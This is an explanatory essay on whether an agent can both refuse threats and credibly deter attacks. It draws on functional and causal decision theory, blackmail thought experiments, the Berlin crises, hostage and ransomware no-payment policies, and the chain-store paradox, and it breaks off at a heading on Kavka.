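# Can an agent refuse all threats and still deter attacks?

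## Two policies that seem to conflict

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory extends this to situations where the result depends on several agents, each trying to anticipate the others. Both apply to threats, in which one party announces that it will do harm unless a second party complies, and the second party must decide whether to give in.

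Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent should ignore threats, so that nobody gains by making them, and should also commit to punishing attacks, so that nobody gains by attacking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed functional decision theory with Nate Soares, endorses both policies. But an agent that promises to punish attacks is also announcing a harm, and potential attackers may themselves have a policy of ignoring threats.

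The Cold War dispute over West Berlin illustrates the difficulty. The Eisenhower administration threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took the city, and regarded this as deterrence. Suppose the Soviet leaders had followed a strict rule of ignoring all threats. The Americans would have had to show them that this was deterrence rather than a threat, and so outside the rule. They could not have appealed to the justice of the Western cause, because decision theory has to work for agents with any goals. If they had no other way to show this, the Soviets would have taken the city, the Americans would have retaliated, and the policies both sides adopted to protect themselves would have led to nuclear war.

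### What the United States threatened

On 12 January 1954, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, announced the general doctrine that the United States would depend primarily on "a great capacity to retaliate instantly by means and at places of our choosing", as quoted in TIME's *The Nation* (1954). According to the text of the speech in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he argued that no local defence could contain Soviet land power, and that an aggressor with plenty of soldiers might attack wherever it expected to meet only soldiers.

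A specific plan for Berlin followed within weeks. Coleman (2000), in *Eisenhower and the Berlin Problem, 1953–1954*, reconstructs it from a declassified policy paper, NSC 5404/1. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and the planners worried mainly about a blockade. If Soviet forces closed the access routes, the United States would issue an ultimatum, send a small armed column up the motorway to test whether the Soviets would resist, and start general mobilisation at the same time. Nobody thought the city could be defended. If fighting broke out, the Americans would send no more troops there and would turn at once to their plans for general war. A Soviet blockade, without any invasion, could therefore start a series of steps that ended in nuclear war.

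On 27 November 1958, Moscow issued an ultimatum demanding that the Western powers leave West Berlin and let it become a free, demilitarised city (AlliiertenMuseum, *The Second Berlin Crisis 1958 to 1962*). Eisenhower met congressional leaders on 6 March 1959 and told them that the United States would "not be threatened or pushed out of Berlin", according to the CIA's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1959), a declassified record taken by his son John. He also told them that an acute crisis might make general war necessary, and that the question was "whether we have the nerve to push our chips into the pot". At the same meeting, then, he refused to yield to the Soviet threat and was convinced that the Soviets would yield to his, though he admitted that firmness could lead to a miscalculation and so to war.

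In public he said less. Five days later a reporter asked whether the United States would use nuclear war to defend Berlin, and Eisenhower replied that he did not know "how you could free anything with nuclear weapons". Later in the session he added that he had not called nuclear war a complete impossibility and that the country would never retreat from its rights (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1959). The day before, Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter had been blunter with senators. Asked whether the "ultimate threat" meant nuclear bombing, he answered that it would have to come to that (Papers Past, *U.S. had A-bomb plan to keep Berlin*). The Senate published his testimony only after Eisenhower's death.

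The Soviet Union withdrew its deadline in May 1959. A CIA overview links the withdrawal to the opening of a foreign ministers' conference. The Soviets may have wanted the talks, so the episode does not prove that the nuclear threat worked. The threat was real, though hedged, which is enough for the theoretical question. That question concerns an idealised version in which the Americans would certainly have retaliated and the Soviets knew this.

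### Terms

A *conditional harm* is a policy of harming someone if they do, or fail to do, a stated thing. The term covers both threats and deterrents without distinguishing between them. The *committer* is the party that adopts the policy, and the *target* is the party whose behaviour the committer wants to change. One party can be both at once. In February 1959, Khrushchev warned that Western fire over access to Berlin would mean the beginning of war, and Eisenhower answered that any shooting would be the Russians' doing (New Zealand Press Association, *U.S. Replies to Khrushchev*).

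An *extortionate threat* is the kind of conditional harm that a threat-ignoring agent means to refuse. A *deterrence commitment* is a conditional harm meant to stop the target from attacking or taking something, and the committer keeps to it even when carrying it out no longer helps. These definitions describe the role each kind of harm plays, but they include no test for telling which kind a given harm is. The Berlin question is a request for such a test.

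An agent with a *threat-ignoring policy* responds to an extortionate threat by acting as it would have if nobody had made the threat. This differs from defiance. A shopkeeper with this policy who was about to close anyway still closes when a gangster orders him to, because the order makes him neither more nor less likely to close.

A conditional harm is *credible* if the target believes that the committer will carry it out. In a San Francisco speech excerpted in TIME, Dulles said that this takes both power and will, and that "one without the other is useless". A target may doubt the will even when the power is intact. In *Report by Dean Acheson*, the former Secretary of State argued in the early 1960s that American nuclear power had not declined, so if the deterrent over Berlin had weakened, it must be because the Soviets believed the Americans would not use that power. Credibility also requires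 a condition that both parties can recognise. Coleman shows that Eisenhower saw early on that the Soviets were likely to encroach on Western rights a little at a time, and he wanted to define in advance an open act that would count as a blockade.

A *commitment* is anything that settles in advance what an agent will do later, even if the agent would then prefer to do something else. A binding contract can be a commitment, and so can a machine that nobody can switch off. Some theorists hold that an agent's way of making decisions can also commit it, without an outside device. Understanding that claim requires comparing decision theories.

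### Causal, functional and updateless choice

The usual example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind would cost the hitchhiker the equivalent of $1,000,000. These figures come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). The question is whether she should pay once she has reached the city.

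*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that causes the best results from now on. Formally, the agent picks the act $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{ACT}=a),\ \text{OBS}=x),$$

where $V$ is the value of the outcome, $x$ is everything she has observed, and $do$ means that she imagines changing her act and whatever the act causes, while holding the rest of the world fixed. In the city the ride is already over. Paying causes a loss of $1,000 and nothing else, so she keeps the money. Back in the desert she can foresee this, and so cannot honestly promise to pay. The driver sees as much and, 99 times out of 100, drives away. A CDT agent would gladly have signed a binding contract in the desert, since signing would have caused the rescue. Without a contract she dies.

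*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the rule of choosing as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts it. (*Logical decision theory*, or LDT, is the name for the wider family.) The formula changes in one place:

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)).$$

Here $P$ stands for the agent's beliefs and $G$ for her map of what depends on what. When she imagines a change in the result of her reasoning, the driver's judgement changes with it, because the driver is in effect predicting that result. Suppose that the driver misjudges honest and dishonest promises equally often. Then a hitchhiker whose procedure returns "pay" loses on average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990. If it returns "do not pay", she loses 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, so she pays. The weak spot is $G$. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how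 to work out from evidence which things depend on an agent's decision procedure, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The gap matters a good deal for threats, because applying the theory to them requires judging whether the threatener would have held back if the target had been the sort to refuse.

An agent is *updateless* if it keeps following the policy that looked best before it received certain information. When the hitchhiker arrives in the city, for example, she learns that the driver has already helped her. In the desert, the best policy was to pay on arrival, and an updateless agent still follows it at the cash machine. FDT does the same here because its formula does not condition on the observation $x$, which only determines which output the agent is choosing. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version in which the agent chooses a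 whole policy, a mapping from observations to actions, and that this makes a difference in some problems with several agents. Being updateless can mean knowingly acting at a loss, as when the hitchhiker hands over $1,000 and gets nothing further in return. An agent who has promised to punish an attack may likewise have to fight a war.

### Chicken and the ultimatum game

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. With illustrative payoffs, A's first and B's second:

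| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to go straight if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will go straight. Let $p$ be A's estimate of the chance that B goes straight. Swerving gives A an average payoff of $-p$, and going straight gives $(1-p) - 10p = 1 - 11p$, so A should swerve whenever $p$ is above one in ten. B can therefore make A swerve without being certain to go straight. If B throws his steering wheel out of the window where A can see it, $p$ rises to 1 and A swerves, unless she has just thrown hers out too, in which case neither can swerve and they crash.

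In the ultimatum game, a proposer first suggests how to split $10 between himself and a responder, in whole dollars. If the responder then accepts, each gets the suggested share, and if she rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money does better by accepting $1 than by rejecting it, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. If she could commit beforehand to rejecting anything below $5, she could protect herself from such a low offer, because a proposer who also cared only about money would offer $5. But she could also use a commitment to impose an equally unfair split on him, because he would offer $9 if she committed to rejecting anything less.

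### Why causal decision theory supports neither policy

A CDT agent who has no way of binding herself cannot ignore a credible threat. The committer will do the harm if she refuses, and nothing she does now can change the fact that he has threatened her. She therefore gives in whenever meeting the demand is less bad for her than suffering the harm. In Chicken, for example, she swerves if the other driver has no steering wheel, because swerving gives her −1 and crashing gives her −10.

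If she is instead the committer and the attack she hoped to prevent has happened, she does not retaliate, because retaliation would leave her worse off and would not undo the attack. An American president who reasoned this way after the fall of West Berlin would be choosing whether to add a nuclear war to the loss of the city. Eisenhower came close to saying this in his remark about freeing things with nuclear weapons. An opponent who can follow this reasoning expects no retaliation, so the threat of it fails to deter the attack in the first place.

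A CDT agent does punish when punishment still causes something useful, such as keeping a thief off the streets or warning the next attacker. She will also take a commitment device if someone offers her one in time. Only attackers who can commit can exploit her, because a robber who follows CDT gains nothing by shooting a victim who has already refused. Among CDT agents who cannot bind themselves and know this about one another, neither threats nor deterrents are credible.

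FDT appears to repair both failures. An FDT agent acts as she would have committed herself to act, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such agents resist extortion in blackmail problems and do not need binding commitments. She can refuse threats and punish attacks because others who foresee these responses have no reason to threaten or attack her. But her opponent may also be an FDT agent. If there is one in Washington and another in Moscow, the Berlin question returns, and neither will resolve it by backing down from weakness of will.

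### Five test cases

In each of these five cases, a committer commits to causing harm if the target acts in a certain way. Any proposed distinction between threats and deterrents has to classify all five.

- A robber stops a traveller and demands money. He will hurt the traveller if the traveller refuses.
- A bank has lent money for a house. If the borrower stops paying the mortgage, the bank will foreclose, which means taking the house and selling it to recover the loan.
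- A state sends convicted thieves to prison. It pays for the prisons, and a sentence does not bring back what the thief took.
- The United States will answer a Soviet seizure of West Berlin with nuclear weapons, at ruinous cost to both countries and probably to the Berliners. This is the idealised version, with the hedging removed.
- A responder in the ultimatum game lets it be known that she will reject any offer she considers unfair. When she rejects one, she gives up her own share in order to deprive the proposer of his.

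## Why refuse threats

Suppose that the traveller in the robbery case has hidden her money, so that the robber can get it only if she tells him where it is. If he hurts her for refusing, he gets nothing and risks a longer prison sentence. A robber who knew for certain that she would refuse would do better to leave her alone and wait for someone else. The argument for ignoring threats extends this reasoning to threats in general, and it has three premises:

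- A committer whose threat fails ends up worse off than if he had not made it.
- He can foresee how the target will respond.
- He makes a threat only if he expects to gain by it.

If all of this is true, he will not threaten anyone whom he knows to be a refuser.

Committers are seldom certain, so it helps to put the argument in terms of chances. Let $g$ be what the committer gains if the target gives in, $c$ what he loses if she refuses, and $q$ his estimate of the chance that she will give in. Threatening her beats doing nothing when

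$$qg > (1-q)c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{c}{g+c}.$$

If the robber stands to gain $500, and hurting the traveller would cost him the equivalent of $4,500, the threat is worth making only if he is more than 90% sure that she will give in. If hurting her would cost him only $5, a 1% chance is enough. A reputation for refusing therefore protects best against threats that the committer would lose a lot by carrying out. When the committer would lose little, the reputation works only if the committer is almost certain that the target will refuse.

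Whether the target should refuse also depends on how often committers wrongly expect her to give in, because if they threaten her and she refuses, she suffers the harm.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares analyze this trade-off in a case that Soares and Fallenstein described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the target. She has written a computer program that will publish it on the internet unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. Her predictions are perfect. When the program starts, it sends the target a letter. The program makes the threat fully credible because nobody has to decide later whether to carry it out.

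A CDT agent who opens the letter compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pays. The blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this. Before the letter came, the same agent would have paid for a device that bound her to refuse.

An FDT agent compares two policies, paying and refusing. If her decision procedure returns "pay" when she receives such a letter, the blackmailer almost certainly sends one, and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", the blackmailer almost certainly sends nothing, and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and the blackmailer, who can follow the same reasoning, leaves her alone.

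Yudkowsky and Soares then let the blackmailer make mistakes. Suppose that she sometimes takes a refuser for a payer, but never misses a payer. The average losses are then as follows:

| Chance of taking a refuser for a payer | Average loss from a policy of paying | Average loss from a policy of refusing | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 | refuses |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 | refuses |
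| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 | pays |

(The paper prints the last rate as 0.011%, but this must be an error, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average.) In general, if the demand is $D$, the harm is $H$, and payers always receive a threat, refusing is the better policy if the committer threatens refusers with a probability below $D/H$, which here is one in a thousand. FDT therefore sometimes recommends paying. If a blackmailer is careless enough to threaten refusers more often than this, an FDT agent pays, because her policy has too little influence on whether the letter comes.

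With an error rate of 0.09%, a few refusers still receive the letter. Such an agent refuses even though she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. Like the hitchhiker who pays once she is in the city, she keeps to the policy that looked best beforehand. She would not want to switch to CDT temporarily either, because blackmailers could exploit an algorithm that switched under pressure.

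A refuser's safety also depends partly on what everyone else does, which the paper leaves out. At the same error rate, the blackmailer loses an average of $900 on each possible target who is a refuser and gains $1,000 on each who is a payer. If a share $f$ of targets are refusers, she makes $1{,}000 - 1{,}900f$ dollars per target, which is a loss once more than about 53% refuse. She would then give up blackmail, and refusers would no longer suffer from her mistakes.

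### The rock argument

Yudkowsky also has a shorter argument, which appears in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a question that a reader posted on the online forum LessWrong on 12 May 2025. He claims that a rational agent should always do at least as well for itself as a rock would. Doing what a rock does is easy, so an agent that is doing worse should just copy the rock. He allows one exception, for an opponent who wants to punish particular ways of deciding and will accept a loss to do it.

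His example starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma adds a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either of them chooses it. With illustrative payoffs for the other outcomes, A's first and B's second, the game is:

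| | B cooperates | B defects | B nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| A nukes | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

The players are computer programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of doing what they say. Suppose A will defect if B cooperates and nuke if B doesn't. If B reads this and picks its best response, it cooperates and gets 0, while A gets 5. If B is instead a rock, a program that always defects, A has no reason to threaten it, since the threat can't change its behaviour and carrying it out would leave A with −100. A's best choice is then to defect, and both get 1, so the rock does better than the program that picked its best response to the threat.

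Yudkowsky wants an agent to respond to offers that benefit both sides but to make no provision for responding to threats. This differs from being a rock, which can't respond to offers either. Two programs can raise their payoffs from 1 each to 3 each when each can verify that the other will reciprocate cooperation.

The LessWrong question replies from the position of a committer who would nuke the rock because other targets are watching. If they saw that rocks went unharmed, they would turn themselves into rocks too and stop paying, so the committer nukes the occasional rock to protect its income. The committer has in effect become a rock as well, one that always takes the aggressive option in a game of Chicken. The question then asks whether an FDT agent would really let both sides get nuked.

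The reply does expose a gap in the argument. A committer may lose something when a threat fails in this encounter and still benefit elsewhere, so the premise about its losses has to cover its dealings with everyone. The same reasoning about reputation supports deterrence commitments. Yudkowsky's exception doesn't clearly cover this case either. He had in mind an opponent who wants to punish certain ways of deciding, whereas this committer punishes rocks to get money.

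This strategy can lose a lot, though. With the payoffs above, the committer gets 5 from each target that gives in and −100 from each rock. If a share $f$ of its targets are rocks, it averages $5 - 105f$. It would get 1 by defecting against everyone, so the strategy does better only if fewer than about one target in 26 is a rock. Compared with a committer who threatens only the targets that will give in, it loses 101 on every rock it nukes and gains 4 for every target that would otherwise have stopped giving in. To come out ahead, it must therefore keep at least 26 other targets giving in for each rock it nukes.

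Whether an FDT agent should give in to such a committer depends on how it came to have its policy. If it would have adopted a policy of nuking even rocks regardless of how its targets decide, refusing only gets her −100 instead of 0, so she should give in. But if it adopted the policy after estimating how its targets would respond, and more than one in 26 of them reason as she does, refusing is better, because a decision procedure that returned "refuse" would have made the policy unprofitable before the committer adopted it. Which situation she is in depends on the map $G$, which is the weak spot of the theory. The rock argument is sound against committers who consider each target separately, but if a committer has many targets and most of them comply, a lone refuser may do worse than those who give in.

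### Refusing once the threat has arrived

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way to become immune to threats in the middle of a robbery, which Parfit retells in *Reasons and Persons*. A robber breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive. He threatens to shoot the owner's children, one by one, unless the owner opens the safe and gives him the gold within five minutes. If the owner hands it over, the robber will probably kill the family anyway, because they could identify his car. If the owner refuses, the robber might shoot one child to show that he is serious. The owner therefore takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks him to go on. The robber can no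 longer get anything by threats, and he has less reason to fear that a man in this state will note down his number plate, so his best course is to run.

Refusal works here even though the robber has already made his threat, because he can still decide not to carry it out. The drug would be useless against Mechanical Blackmail, where nobody can call off the program once the letter has arrived. Drinking the drug causes the robber to leave, so a CDT agent would drink it too. Parfit concludes that it is rational for the owner to make himself irrational for a while, but that what he does under the drug is still irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and claim that acting on the best disposition is itself rational, with no need for a drug.

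The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recommended major revisions, rejects that further claim in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who has committed an indiscretion whose exposure would ruin them, and who can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people will react, though not infallible. The victim is certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing would send no useful signal to later blackmailers. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. A known refuser would probably not have received the demand, but this victim already has, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

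The $1 payment makes the example more extreme than it needs to be. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of refusing to pay makes sense only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. At an error rate of one in ten thousand, which most people would call extremely reliable, refusing would cost $100 on average, so an FDT agent would pay the dollar. Schwarz and the FDT theorist do disagree about a blackmailer who errs less than once in a million times. He admits that this settles little, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

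Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT agents end up with more. Schwarz answers that this depends on which cases one counts. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers come out ahead only if one also counts the letters they never receive, as an engineer would when designing an agent to do well over its whole life. Schwarz accepts that counting this way is sensible. But the best design depends on the agent's environment, and it would be unwise to build an FDT agent in a world where someone made a point of punishing such agents.

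He also argues that FDT's recommendations depend on more than the effects of an agent's own disposition. Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children, and he knows they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents chose not to have children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So under FDT he should have children and be miserable, even though he already exists. The blackmail victim reasons in much the same way when she accepts ruin because people who refuse blackmail rarely receive letters.

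Yudkowsky and Soares concede that someone could set up a situation to punish any given decision theory. They claim an advantage only in what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she decides. Blackmail is fair in this sense, because the blackmailer cares only about whether the target will pay. They do not yet have an exact definition of fairness, and they admit that refusing a blackmail letter already in one's hand is odd. They answer the charge that an FDT agent imagines she can control the past by pointing out that CDT agents do something similar. In a deterministic world, only one action is physically possible for a CDT agent, but she still has to imagine taking the others in order to choose. FDT agents imagine different outputs of their decision procedure for the same purpose.

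Schwarz also suggests making an agent refuse by changing what it wants. Someone so proud that he would rather ruin himself and the blackmailer than give in will refuse under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone, just as she would an FDT agent. Refusal deters threats equally well whether it comes from pride, a drug or a decision theory, provided that the blackmailer can see that the agent will refuse. The two sides therefore agree that an agent often benefits from being known to refuse, but they disagree about whether an agent without such pride has a reason to refuse once the threat has arrived.

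### Kidnappers and no-concessions policies

All of this assumes that committers adjust their behaviour to the target's policy. Governments that refuse to pay ransom have assumed the same. In 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. Their demands included the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told reporters that the United States would not give in to blackmail. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), the hostage-takers heard his remarks on a broadcast and murdered two Americans and a Belgian hours later. Nixon's answer to a question about this one crisis became general American policy.

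The economists Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler examined such pledges in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain* (1988). In their model, terrorists decide whether to take hostages by weighing the chance of a concession against the risk of failure. A government's promise never to negotiate stops them only if they believe it and get nothing they value from hostage-taking that wins no concession. If someone important is taken hostage, the government may find giving in less harmful than holding out, and terrorists who foresee this will disregard the promise. Such a government is in the same position as the CDT agent with the blackmail letter.

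Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model to detect when the rate of kidnapping shifted. They estimate that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978 to 2013. These figures suggest that kidnappers respond to what they expect to gain. However, the data are observational, and a terrorist group might win more concessions and take more hostages because it is growing stronger.

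Sandler argued that terrorists would have kidnapped many more Americans if the United States had paid, though he did not claim that refusing keeps a country's citizens safe. By his count, the United States had 84 kidnapping victims since 2001, more than any other country, because terrorists kept seizing Americans for publicity and propaganda. Since the United States did not pay, his argument relies on what happened to countries that did make concessions.

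Brian Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking at the RAND Corporation since the early 1970s, is more doubtful that refusing concessions deters kidnapping. In 1972 the State Department asked RAND for help with negotiating strategy, and his team studied cases in nine countries. They found little correlation between a government's negotiating policy and whether further kidnappings followed, Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* He reaches much the same view after reviewing the following decades. RAND's summary of his review adds that one recent study disagrees, concluding that American ransom payments would have led to more kidnappings.

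His explanations show where the argument for refusal fails in practice. Kidnappers may not know the American policy or may not believe it, and they have had reason to doubt it. Private American citizens and companies have always been free to pay, and other governments have made concessions to free American hostages. In the 1980s the United States itself secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon. Even after a successful rescue, terrorists elsewhere thought the story of the rescue was cover for a payment. Kidnappers also often wanted something that an American refusal could not deny them. Most of the demands in the early cases went to other governments. Some groups wanted attention or used their captives as shields against military attack. Others made demands that they knew nobody would meet, so that they could kill the hostages and blame the government, and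 these groups lost nothing when the target refused.

The think tank New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Its *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. The American total is far above Sandler's 84, so the two must be counting different things. New America's counts are not adjusted for how many people of each nationality were in dangerous places. New America attributes kidnapping mainly to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

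The two results may be compatible. Brandt and his co-authors asked whether kidnapping increases after terrorists have won concessions, and New America asked whether kidnappers avoid the citizens of countries that refuse. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can find, ransoms from some countries will encourage them to take more hostages of every nationality. Refusing would then reduce kidnapping only if enough countries did it, and a country that refused while others paid would get little protection. Its hostages would still be less likely to be freed. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* reports that jihadist groups freed eight out of ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in three Britons and one in four Americans.

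A government can have other reasons to refuse. Jenkins lists several that his team accepted in the 1970s. Freeing prisoners undermines the courts, ransom money pays for further attacks, and political concessions let hostage-takers influence foreign policy. He opposes government payments, though he has helped private clients to ransom captives. Kidnapping declines where the police catch the kidnappers, the courts punish them severely and the authorities break up their gangs, and he thinks these measures reduce it most. That supports punishing attacks more than it supports refusing demands.

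### The British plan to ban ransomware payments

Ransomware gangs are closer to the committers in the theory. They encrypt or steal an organisation's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. Most of those that attack the United Kingdom are based in Russia and want money, according to *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Because they want money more than publicity, they should have little interest in a victim who is certain not to pay.

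On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransomware demands. The ban would cover hospitals, schools and councils, as well as power stations and transport hubs. Its stated aim is to discourage criminals from attempting attacks that will bring them no money. Central government already had a policy of not paying. The new measures are to go into the National Security Bill and were not yet law in early December. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* reports that they follow a consultation that began in January 2025, in which nearly three quarters of respondents backed a targeted ban. It adds that in December the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban.

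Private firms outside the critical sectors could still pay ransoms. Medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and tell the authorities about any payment, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. The government has said that banning all private companies from paying would be disproportionate. An earlier proposal would have made firms notify the government before paying, but the December announcement did not mention it.

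The ban would work as a commitment device for the organisations it covers. A hospital that reasons causally would pay today if it valued its records at more than the ransom. If paying could also bring a fine or another sanction, the hospital would still have a reason to refuse after the attack. But if the penalty were too light, a hospital that cannot treat patients without its records might prefer to pay both the ransom and the fine, and a gang that expected this would attack anyway.

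The ban may also do little to deter gangs if they lose little when an attack fails. When this loss, $c$, is small, even a slight chance of payment makes an attempt worthwhile, and a gang that attacks whatever system it can get into may not find out who owns it until afterwards. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, told the BBC that a ban might push organisations to become more resilient, but she doubted that it would stop the attacks unless it covered many more organisations. James Neilson of the security company OPSWAT expects gangs to move on to organisations outside the ban, which would protect hospitals but expose private firms to more attacks. He also points out that many public bodies already had policies against paying. Gangs have attacked British public services anyway, so they either did not know about those policies, did not believe them, or had too little to lose by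 trying.

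## Why keep deterrence commitments

A policy of refusing threats does not protect against someone who takes what he wants without making a demand. The Soviet Union could have seized West Berlin without asking for anything, and a robber may search the traveller's bags himself. A potential victim can try to deter such attacks by committing to punish whoever attacks her. But if she reasons causally, she will not want to punish anyone after an attack, and an attacker who foresees this will not be deterred.

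The obvious reason to keep a deterrence commitment is that punishing one attacker, even at a loss, may discourage many others who are watching. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this reason is harder to defend than it seems.

### The chain-store paradox

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain with a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he does, the chain can share the market with him or start a price war that hurts them both. With illustrative payoffs that fit the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* by Kreps and Wilson (1982), each town looks like this:

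| What happens | Rival's payoff | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The rival enters and the chain shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| The rival enters and the chain fights | −0.5 | −1 |

Every rival can see what happened in the earlier towns. If all 20 stayed out, the chain would earn 40, so it seems worth fighting the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. Backward induction, which means working out the last move first, leads to a different result:

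- In the twentieth town there are no later rivals to frighten. Fighting gives the chain −1 and sharing gives it 0, so it shares. The rival foresees this and enters.
- In the nineteenth town, the chain already knows that the last rival will enter whatever it does now. Fighting would cost it 1 and gain it nothing, so it shares again, and this rival enters too.
- The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first.

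All 20 rivals therefore enter, and the chain earns nothing. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still confidently expect it to share. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and thought that a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people really do.

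If a single rival believes the chain's promise to fight, he stays out, and the promise costs the chain nothing. Neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. But the equilibrium depends on the rival believing that the chain would fight if he entered, even though fighting would then be against the chain's interest. The promise therefore fails a stricter test that Selten proposed, *perfectness*, which requires players to choose rationally even at points in the game that they never expect to reach.

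### How a little doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by letting rivals think that the chain may be "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing, perhaps because its costs are low or it enjoys being tough. The chain knows whether it is strong or "weak", and a weak chain has the payoffs in the table. If a weak chain shares even once, rivals learn that it is weak, and Selten's argument then applies to all the remaining towns. It therefore has a reason to fight early rivals so that later ones still think it may be strong.

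With these payoffs, a rival stays out when $n$ towns remain, including his own, if he thinks the chain is strong with probability above $(1/2)^n$. Suppose the rivals start with a probability of one in ten. This is more than 1/16 but less than 1/8, so rivals stay out as long as at least four towns remain. The first 17 of the 20 rivals never enter, and a weak chain earns 34 on average instead of nothing.

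Deterrence breaks down only near the end. With three towns left, the rival enters. A strong chain always fights and a weak one fights a third of the time, so the chance of a price war is 40% (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3). If the chain fights, the next rival raises his estimate of the chance that it is strong from 10% to 25% (0.1/0.4), which leaves him indifferent between entering and staying out.

Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong keeps rivals out while more than ten towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts found the same pattern when rivals instead see a small chance that the chain follows a simple rule, such as always fighting. They trace Selten's result to *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows sharing is the chain's best response, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Deterrence can return even when every rival knows that the chain would lose by fighting, as long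 as each is unsure whether the others know it.

A committer who would not punish at a loss can therefore still deter attacks, provided that some agents would and attackers cannot rule out that she is one of them. An agent who keeps her commitments on principle would serve as the "strong" type, and a CDT agent could profit by imitating her for most of the game.

This solution has two limits that matter for Berlin. First, if both sides have a reputation to protect, each may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give in. Kreps and Wilson model this with a single rival who gets repeated chances to enter and who may be the type that profits even from a price war. The result resembles the game of Chicken, and the two may keep fighting although both will almost certainly lose in the short run. Second, reputation gives the chain no reason to fight in the last town. A nuclear war over Berlin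 might have left no one to deter afterwards, so the American position was much closer to the chain's in the last town than in the first.

### Kavka and the intention to retaliate

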